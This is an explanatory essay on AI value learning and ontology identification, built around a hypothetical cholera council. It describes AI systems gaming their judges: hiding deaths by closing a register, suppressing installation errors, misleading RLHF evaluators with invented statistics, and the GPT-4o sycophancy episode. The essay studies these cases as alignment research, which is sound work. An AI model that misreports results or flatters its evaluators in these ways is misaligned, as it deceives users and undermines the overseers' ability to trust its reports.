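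The designers could require the AI to teach the council first, but an AI that chose lessons to raise its own score might teach whatever made its plans look good. Suppose it teaches honestly and the council accepts its forecasts. If the council still deducts 40 points for foul air, and both tar smoke and flushing clear the air, the scores become −30 for burning tar, −44 for closing the pump, −60 for flushing and −70 for doing nothing. The AI then burns tar, and 30 people per thousand die. The AI would close the pump only if the council also lowered its foul-air penalty below 26 points.

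## Combining the AI's predictions with the person's judgement

The council's model ranks flushing the cesspools first because the council expects 5 deaths per thousand instead of 60. But if the council saw 60 deaths per thousand in the town's register, it would know something had gone badly wrong, whatever it believed about air. People can often judge results they couldn't have predicted. An AI might therefore make the predictions and leave only the judging to the person.

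Taylor's best idea, the version of maximising in the human model that also uses the AI's predictions, was a rule of this kind. It would not use the AI's internal representation of the world. She gave no formula, but one way to write the rule is

π₄ = argmax over π of E[V_H(o)], with o distributed according to Ω_AI

V_H(o) = E[U_H(ω) | o], with ω distributed according to Ω_H

Here o is everything the person will observe. For each policy, the AI predicts these observations with its own model, then works out what the person would conclude from them and how good they would think that is. The AI doesn't need an ontology map φ, because the person and the AI have the same possible observations.

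In the cholera example, suppose that the council observes the deaths in the register and the smell in the streets, and takes both at face value. (In its own model burning tar always leaves 20 deaths per thousand, so we have to assume that it trusts the register more than its theory.)

| Action | Deaths in the register | Smell | Judged score | Score by the council's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
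| Burn tar | 30 | none | −30 | −20 |
| Close the pump | 4 | foul | −44 | −70 |
| Flush cesspools | 60 | none | −60 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 30 | foul | −70 | −70 |

Flushing drops from first place to third, and the AI burns tar instead. The death toll is 30 per thousand, half of what it was when the AI planned with the council's forecasts. The council would give the options these same scores if it accepted the AI's forecasts, but here nobody had to persuade it. Closing the pump still scores lower than burning tar, because the rule corrects the council's predictions but keeps its 40-point penalty for foul air.

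### Controlling what the judge sees

The AI might also have a fifth option, which is to burn tar and stop recording deaths. The register then stays blank and the streets don't smell. If the council takes a blank register to mean that nobody has died, it scores the result 0, the highest possible score. The AI therefore picks this option, and 30 people per thousand die as before.

The obvious remedy is to show the council the plan as well as the results, so that V_H depends on both. The council then knows why the register is blank and has to rely on its own forecast of 20 deaths per thousand from burning tar. The plan therefore scores −20, which is still better than the −30 for burning tar with the register open, because an over-optimistic judge gives a higher score when there is no evidence. The council will reject the plan only if it also objects to closing the register by more than 10 points.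 It would probably object much more strongly than that to an order to stop counting the dead during an epidemic, so in this case seeing the plan is enough.

A person's judgement of a plan isn't enough if they can read the plan but not understand its effects. Suppose the AI proposes to carry the sick to a hospital on a hill outside the town. The council likes the idea because it thinks hill air is healthy. The patients keep dying at the same rate, but another parish records their deaths. Since the town's own register shows no deaths, the council believes the hill air has cured everyone, and it sees nothing suspicious in the plan. An AI that searched millions of plans could find many whose effects were harder to recognise than this one's.

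### Learning from ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings, has the same structure, with the world in place of Ω_AI. The system acts, and the world determines the result. An evaluator sees part of that result and rates what they believe happened. Training then makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If evaluators rate hidden failures above visible ones, training will make hiding failures more common, even if the system doesn't predict anything or intend to fool anyone.

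Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this does to the trained policy. Let G be the true value of a sequence of events, and G_obs the value the evaluator gives it after seeing only the observations. The evaluator's overestimation and underestimation are

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best, and define two ways for it to go wrong:

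- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the trained policy more, on average, and also thinks it is better.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the trained policy less, on average, but it is actually worse.

Closing the register is deceptive inflation. If the town's doctors spent their days writing reports to impress the council while their patients went untreated, that would be overjustification.

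Their main theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Because the preferred policy looks better but is worse, its average G_obs − G must be higher than the best policy's. G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, so either E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ in a policy that also looks better is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ in a policy that is also worse is overjustification.

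In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, another piece of Nvidia software. The drivers are worth 1 point. CUDA adds 10 if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts a further r points because the user dislikes not being told.

Suppose r is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. When the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to have hidden a failure (worth −5 in total) or to have stopped after the drivers (worth 1). They therefore value such a log at −2.

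| Plan | True expected value | Expected value as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide its errors. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to assign a probability above 5/(5 + r) to there being a failure when the log is silent. This threshold is 83% when r is 1. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on simulated evaluators, the policies' behaviour changed at the predicted threshold.

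The evaluator's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of working and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator would rate the resulting log at −4.4. An attempt with full logging is worth −2.5, and the evaluator rates it correctly. The assistant therefore learns to attempt CUDA with full logging, even though it will probably fail, because this shows the evaluator that it isn't hiding anything.

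Lang and colleagues also describe an ideal case in which the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the events and reasons perfectly from the true laws of the environment. The true and judged values then agree. The council can meet the first condition by reading the plan, but to meet the second it would need to understand cholera as well as the AI does.

### Pushing a reward model too far

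During training, the ratings usually come from a reward model rather than directly from people. Its ratings can differ from those human evaluators would give, and the evaluators can also be wrong.

Gao and colleagues measured the first gap in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their experiment needed far more ratings than people could easily supply, so a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for the humans. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell, while the systems were still being rewarded by the proxy for going further. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the formula

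R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1. The score is back where it started at log d = α/β. At that point d is e times its value at the peak, so the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 7.4 nats and all the improvement has gone by 55 nats.

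Some newer methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits them, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. A parabola in d fits about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. It is also unclear how much additional data would help. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes.

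The optimiser's curse explains part of the fall, since training favours answers that the proxy overrates. But all these measurements used one model in place of people, so they can't show whether optimisation also exploits the mistakes of real evaluators.

### Experiments with real evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model based on Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote short programs.

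For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments on this task and one based on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which roughly matches how people check code. Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

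| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. They used the full three minutes on answers and spent slightly longer on programs than before (558 seconds, up from 540), so they were not being lazy.

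The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. Their arguments included invented statistics that sounded authoritative, and no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed an evaluator's first test.

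When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. They also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance, although a similar one had almost perfectly detected flawed programs in a model deliberately trained to write them.

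*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) considerably weakens these findings. It reports that the original code cut each passage to about 480 tokens during training. GPT-4o classified some 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

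They then repeated the general-reward experiment with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. They no longer saw any sign of reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while accuracy falls.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't fit this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, yet the reward hacking didn't come back. So the newer model or the prompt must have made a difference too. The test still shows that the original result was fragile.

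The forum version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that popular training software commonly truncates long inputs. They withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to represent people who have no time to check a long document.

This defence is reasonable but changes what the experiment is evidence for. A judge who can't see the passage is judging from partial observations, and the model learned to please that judge, as we would expect from Lang and colleagues' theory. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when judges have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and had no human evaluators, so the programming result in particular is still open. The code truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions,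 which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but the reviewers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in products, where the feedback came from users rather than paid evaluators. In a well-known case, users' approval distorted the training of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was a main model behind ChatGPT.

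OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT‑4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may sometimes have made the problem worse.

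The checks before release had similar weaknesses to the training. OpenAI's automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In small-scale trials, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

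These users could read everything the chatbot wrote, but when they rated it they couldn't yet know how the advice would turn out. A rating given a month later might have been quite different. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead developers as well as a training algorithm. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up ratings, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

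### Modelling what the judge believes

An AI that knows what evaluators can see and what they conclude from it can interpret their ratings accordingly. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. When they built the evaluator's beliefs into the learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the best policy in three of the four.

The exception was the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The algorithm can therefore learn from the ratings only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. It can wrongly infer that the evaluator especially likes successes with suppressed errors, and more ratings would not correct this. According to Lang and colleagues, the algorithm's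 success in one of the other three examples was luck, because the ratings there left a similar ambiguity.

The algorithm had to know the evaluator's exact beliefs, expressed as probabilities for whole sequences of events. Real people don't form such beliefs. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré suggest a more realistic version in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They represent a belief as a list of features the person cares about, with a number for how strongly the person thinks each one is present. A rating is then the sum, over all features, of

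believed strength × how much the person values the feature

They illustrate the idea with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so they approved. Ordinary RLHF treats their approval as a reason to put the hand in front of the ball. An AI that knew what the evaluators believed would treat the same approval as evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball.

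Nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré ask how good a substitute has to be. They prove that the AI can use its own features if each of the person's features is a weighted sum of them, with weights that agree with what the person believes on seeing each observation. The AI doesn't need to know the weights, but the ratings must be informative enough to leave no gap like the one in the CUDA example. Lang and Forré propose looking for suitable features inside large pretrained models, but they report no experiments.

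Such an AI could learn that the council scored a blank register 0 because it took the blank to mean that nobody had died. The AI would then try to prevent deaths, and would gain nothing by closing the register. But to do this it has to decide which states of its own model count as deaths and which count as foul air. Taylor's suggestion avoided that question because the judge scored only observations, but an AI that corrects for the judge's mistakes has to answer it.

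## Computing a map from the AI's model to the person's model

Even if the AI knows both models completely, including every state, every law and what the person would observe in each state, it still needs a way to decide which of the person's states best describes each of its own. When Taylor proposed translation, she pointed to a method that Peter de Blanc developed at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

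De Blanc considered a single agent whose model of the world improves. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc called this an "ontological crisis". For translation, the person's model corresponds to the agent's old model, and the AI's model corresponds to the new one.

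### Making each model simulate the other

The method applies to models like Taylor's with a finite number of states, so de Blanc writes their laws as matrices whose columns are probability distributions. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ that gives the probabilities of the next state, and an output matrix A gives the probabilities of observations. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. The map φ is also a matrix, and each column gives a probability distribution over old states for one new state. Taylor's formula for U_AI then gives the utility of each new state.

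De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models were identical except for their labels, φ should match the labels up, and if they were nearly identical, φ should do so approximately. He therefore added a second map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse, and wanted each model to be able to simulate the other.

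To simulate the new model, the AI translates a new state into old states with φ, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to the new model's prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will see, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

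De Blanc measures closeness with the same KL divergence that language-model developers use as a penalty. In D(P‖Q), P is now the true distribution and Q the approximation, so D is infinite if Q rules out something that can happen. For two matrices, D is the sum of the divergences between their columns. The AI chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

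(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, so the sizes of the matrices don't fit. The version here follows de Blanc's description in words.)

### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end, and de Blanc wanted to see whether his criterion would give that result.

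No map can make these two models match exactly. Three steps right from the left end bring the agent to the right end of the old corridor, but only to the fourth cell of the new one. De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them by hill-climbing, which means making small changes that reduce the total mismatch. The best result of ten runs was this:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model | Translated utility |
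|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as it should, partly because it can see the ends. If φ mapped the new right end to any other old cell with certainty, the old model would predict the wrong observation there, and the mismatch would be infinite.

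The middle of the corridor fits less well. When the old model simulates moving right from new cell 2, it puts the agent in new cell 3 with probability 0.283 and in new cell 4 with probability 0.715. The agent actually arrives in new cell 3, so this prediction adds log(1/0.283), or about 1.3 nats, to the mismatch. Translating the new middle cell into the old model and back returns the same cell only 28% of the time, so De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers the original state holds at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle.

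Suppose the agent instead wanted to be in the second cell of the old corridor, which is second from the left and third from the right. φ would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 a utility of 0.503, so the agent would go to cell 2. That is correct if it wanted to be second from the left, but if it wanted to be third from the right, it should have gone to cell 3. The old utility function and the structure of the two models are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only these can determine which the agent wanted.

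### When the old model is wrong

De Blanc says his criterion is ad hoc and covers only one class of models, and that the computation is impractical for large ones. Even in a problem with nine states in total, his program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, and each could translate the same goal differently. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths and changes to the agent's sensors.

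The council presents a more basic difficulty. De Blanc expected the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. That expectation is reasonable for an agent that has miscounted the cells in a corridor, but less so for the council, which is wrong about what its actions do.

A later forum post, *REPL's and ELK*, has the same difficulty in a simpler form. It uses one map, F, from the AI's states to the person's. The AI can predict the next state with its own model and then translate the result, or it can translate the present state first and then predict with the person's model. The post proposes learning the F that minimises the sum of the distance between the two results and a multiple of the difference in their utilities.

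Suppose the AI closes the pump and the council doesn't find out how many people die. Predicting with the AI's model and then translating gives 4 deaths per thousand, while translating first and then predicting with the council's model gives 30, because the council thinks the pump is irrelevant. F can reduce this disagreement by translating the AI's 4 deaths as 30, so the training would favour a map that reproduces the council's mistake. This pressure should largely disappear if the council sees the death toll, because both models would then update on it, but it remains for anything the council can't observe.

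A reader commenting on the post raised a different objection: the proposal assumes designers already know how to find "the state according to the AI/human". De Blanc can assume this because both of his models are handwritten.

In a forum comment, Taylor compares a mismatch of this kind to a warp. If someone is wrong about how many rooms a house has and how they connect, their floor plan has to stretch in places to line up with the real one. The closer the map is to a homomorphism, the less it warps. A homomorphism here is a map that gives the same result whether you predict first and then translate, or translate first and then predict.

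### Two maps for foul air

In the cholera example, φ has to say which states of the AI's model count as "foul air". One candidate is any state in which the streets smell. Another is any state in which the thing that carries the disease is still reaching people. The AI knows that this is contaminated water, so under the second map closing the pump removes the "foul air" and burning tar does not. With the AI's own forecasts of deaths, the scores are:

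| Action | Deaths per thousand | Score if foul air means smell | Score if foul air means whatever carries the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn tar | 30 | −30 | −70 |
| Close the pump | 4 | −44 | −4 |
| Flush cesspools | 60 | −60 | −100 |
| Do nothing | 30 | −70 | −70 |

The AI burns tar under the first map and closes the pump under the second. Under a stricter version of the second map, some "foul air" might remain after the pump closes, since 4 people per thousand still die. Closing the pump would then score −44, which is still the highest score.

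If the AI gives the second map probability p and averages the scores, burning tar is worth −30 − 40p and closing the pump is worth −44 + 40p. Closing the pump scores higher when p exceeds 14/80, or 0.175. It can therefore be the better choice even if the AI thinks the second map is unlikely, because burning tar leads by only 14 points under the first map, while closing the pump leads by 66 under the second. With a foul-air penalty of k points instead of 40, the threshold is (1 − 26/k)/2. This is always below one half, so closing the pump scores higher whenever the second map is at least as likely as the first, however much the council dislikes foul air.

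De Blanc's criterion gives no principled way to choose between the two maps. In the council's model, foul air both smells and kills. The first map preserves what the council observes, which affects the observation terms (those with A), while the second preserves what foul air does to people, which affects the transition terms (those with T). The total includes transition terms for every action but observation terms only once, so dividing "burn tar" into ten slightly different actions would give the transition terms more weight. This could change which map the criterion prefers even though the council's wishes had not changed.

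The missing information is about what the council values. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a similar question about learning a map from data that contains only answers to factual questions: if finding the right map requires understanding human values, where does that understanding come from?

### The diamond maximiser

Translation might work better for a clear concept than for a confused one like foul air. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, posed the test case of specifying a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

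*Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why the task is still hard. The designers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of. Even if they do, they may not know how to find carbon in the AI's model.

AIXI, for example, considers every computable explanation of its sense data. A program that accurately predicts the images from a webcam presumably contains some representation of the scene, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon atoms in that representation. The designers could reward AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds, but it would then take over the webcam and show itself such pictures.

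The designers might instead restrict the AI to models in a format they understand. If they knew only the physics of 1900, they might allow only universes made of classical atoms, each labelled with its element. The AI could then count the diamonds in any universe it considered. But none of these universes directly explains evidence of quantum physics. When the AI saw such evidence, its simplest explanation would be a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do to our universe.

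Arbital adds that an AI which gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves the same as one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens there. An AI can therefore lose its goal just by being unable to represent the world in which the goal should apply.

A sensible AI would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and says that nobody had proposed a formula for it, though De Blanc's φ is arguably such a formula for very small models. Even for diamonds, rebinding can require a judgement about values. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the original goal doesn't specify whether it counts. Arbital compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts of a human mind but not others.

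A commenter on the page called the problem an artefact of the example. Diamonds are so simple that designers are tempted to write a definition directly into a fixed model of the world, which nobody expects to work for human values. An AI that had learned what a programmer is could use the same learning process to recognise programmers after a change in physics. This seems a good answer where the examples the AI learned from still form a single category. But if bad smells and disease always occurred together in the council's experience, the AI can't tell from the council's examples of foul air which of the two the council meant.

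The problem also doesn't depend on discoveries in physics. According to Arbital, an AI would probably run into it much earlier, for instance when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

### Describing the goal in advance

Designers could describe what they want and let the AI look for it in whatever model it learns. To find diamond, a program might search for objects made of six parts of one kind and six of another, with six of a third kind nearby, each linked to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. Hibbard (2012) had already worked through simpler cases of this approach in *Model-based Utility Functions*, where agents first learn a model of their environment and then calculate utility from the model's states.

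In one example, the environment has three variables, each either true or false. The agent observes two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The designers don't know how the agent will represent the environment, so they specify the target as the variable it doesn't observe. After enough training, the agent very probably learns a model in which exactly one variable fits that description.

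The agent can also overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard shows that it has no reason to. The variables follow a regular sequence with a 1% chance of a deviation at each step, so an agent that stopped watching would guess them less accurately. An AI that scored the deaths in its own model would likewise have no reason to close the register. Hibbard supports this with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. He notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer value further observations.

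Hibbard's method shifts the difficulty from finding φ to writing the description. If the description fits no part of the AI's model, or fits several, the AI may fail or have to keep learning. Hibbard assumes that matching algorithms exist but doesn't explain how they work. He thinks human designers could make their descriptions flexible enough for the physical world, and gives a person's health as an example. But a description of foul air as "the bad-smelling substance that causes disease" would match nothing in the AI's model.

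### Rescuing a utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that an AI should not conclude that a person's goal no longer applies just because it finds nothing matching the person's description of it. By default, if X turns out to be made of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It would be more sensible for them to value that motion than to lament that the universe contains no real warmth.

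The mapping is harder to compute when one word covers several things. People who valued "heat" might have had both fireplaces and chilli peppers in mind. They could value both underlying phenomena, or decide on reflection that they care about only one.

Sometimes a value also depends on a false theory. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and came to value the fluid. Arbital suggests that when they learn caloric doesn't exist, they go back to the liking for warmth they had before the theory and restate it in terms of the new physics. The alternative is to value whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity.

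This advice suits the council because its idea of foul air contains a false theory of disease. The AI would have to ask why the council came to dislike foul air. If the only reason was that it seemed to kill people, the 40-point penalty was a mistaken way of counting deaths, and the AI should drop it. Closing the pump then scores −4, burning tar and doing nothing each score −30, and flushing the cesspools scores −60. If the council would have disliked the smell anyway, some of the penalty remains, and only evidence about the council can show how much.

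One test, from Arbital, is to imagine that people had always known the truth. A council that grew up with germ theory might still dislike stench, but would probably penalise it much less. This test seems more promising than comparing the structure of the two models, because its result depends on why people hold a value. But the AI has to predict what imaginary people would have come to want, and it can't check that prediction against their behaviour.

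How far back to go is also unclear. Arbital notes that a belief in souls created equal by God seems to have contributed to opposition to slavery. Someone who rejects that belief would still want to keep the conclusion that slavery is wrong. Arbital leaves several options open, including keeping explicit moral theories wherever they don't need much stretching, and starting again from the feelings people had before any theory. It presents rescuing as a recommendation, not a logical requirement, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth would also be consistent.

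### How reliable the map would have to be

Even if people agreed on a principle for choosing φ, the AI would have to apply it almost without error. Taylor gave two reasons for this in her post on the value-learning sovereign.

First, the map has to handle abstract concepts. She used autonomy as her example. If the AI manipulates somebody, φ should translate the result as a state in which that person has little autonomy, even if they feel entirely free. This is much harder than recognising diamonds. Concepts like autonomy contain value judgements and may not help the AI predict anything, so it might have no reason to form them. In the worst case, which *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* assumes for the sake of argument, a faithful translation might be too long to fit in the system.

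Her second reason is that the AI searches for the highest-scoring plan. If φ translates even one terrible future as a wonderful one, the AI may choose the plan that leads to it. A map therefore has to be right for nearly every future the AI could bring about, including those unlike anything people have seen.

De Blanc's criterion doesn't provide this kind of reliability, because it adds up errors over all states. Suppose each of a million states contributes 0.1 nats to the mismatch, for a total of 100,000 nats. If the prediction for one state gives the true result a probability of only 1%, that state contributes log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The total hardly changes, but the AI could base its whole plan on that state.

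Taylor considered having people inspect the plan before the AI carried it out. If they predicted its effects with their own model, they could miss important ones. For example, if the plan used nanotechnology and nanotechnology did nothing in their model, they would expect the plan to have little effect. The AI could instead predict the effects itself and use φ to describe them in the person's terms. This might reveal that the AI had misunderstood U_H, because people would see a future they disliked. But Taylor thought errors in φ were more likely, and an error in φ would also distort the description people were checking.

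## When a human concept has a counterpart in the AI's model

De Blanc's method matches two whole models at once. An AI acting for the council needs to match only the concepts of deaths and foul air, because the council's utility function depends on nothing else. For each concept, the AI could check whether its own model contains a counterpart and, if so, identify it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the *pointers problem*. People feel that their concepts point to real things, and the problem is to find out what, if anything, those concepts point to.

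### Valuing things nobody observes

People see and hear a small part of the world and infer the rest. A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that an agent infers rather than observes, such as another person's happiness. Most of what people value is latent. Someone who cares about strangers wants them to be happy whether or not she ever finds out how they are. Even if she meets them, she has to infer their happiness from evidence such as a smile.

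In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes what happens if an AI confuses the variable with the evidence for it. Suppose the AI shows a woman pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In some, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. She ranks a world low if she notices mass graves in a picture of a news broadcast. But most of the pictures don't show the graves, and if she doesn't notice any, she ranks the world as if nothing were wrong. The AI may conclude that she only wants genocides kept out of the news.

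An AI could correct this by pursuing what she values instead of her estimate of it, but only if the variable in her head matches something in the world. Wentworth's counterexample is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. Since ghosts don't exist, an AI with an accurate model of the world has nothing to optimise for this person.

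Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because they may approve a plan without understanding its effects, as with the hospital on the hill. Watching what people do doesn't solve it either. Most strangers' happiness never depends on the woman's choices, so her choices can't show how much she cares about it.

Wentworth concludes that the AI faces a dilemma. If it maximises utility in the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, as when it flushes the cesspools. If it translates the person's values into its own model, the variables those values depend on may not exist there. Wentworth considers this dilemma the main conceptual barrier to aligning any AI except one that purely imitates people, which he thinks has mostly unrelated problems.

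He also thinks that some concepts clearly have counterparts. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree teaches you something about the others. An alien with a very different picture of the world could still notice the pattern, because it helps with prediction. The AI therefore needs a way to distinguish concepts like "tree" from concepts like "ghost".

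### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers such a test for a simple setting. Two agents, Alice and Bob, who can stand for the person and the AI, have models of the same world. They give the same probabilities to two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements made in different places. But each explains them with a latent variable of their own, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob, and these may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows his can calculate hers.

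The answer uses two conditions on a latent Λ:

- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so learning one tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two well-separated portions of the gas, each containing a huge number of molecules. You can find the temperature by measuring either portion, so it is redundant. Once you know the temperature, learning the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion gives you practically no further information about those in the other, so the temperature also mediates.

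Other facts about the gas fail one of the conditions. The speed of a particular molecule in the first portion isn't redundant, because the second portion contains no information about it. Whether the gas is warmer than 20°C is redundant but doesn't mediate, because even when you know this, you can still learn a lot more about one portion by measuring the other.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning that it fully explains why they are related. They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses.

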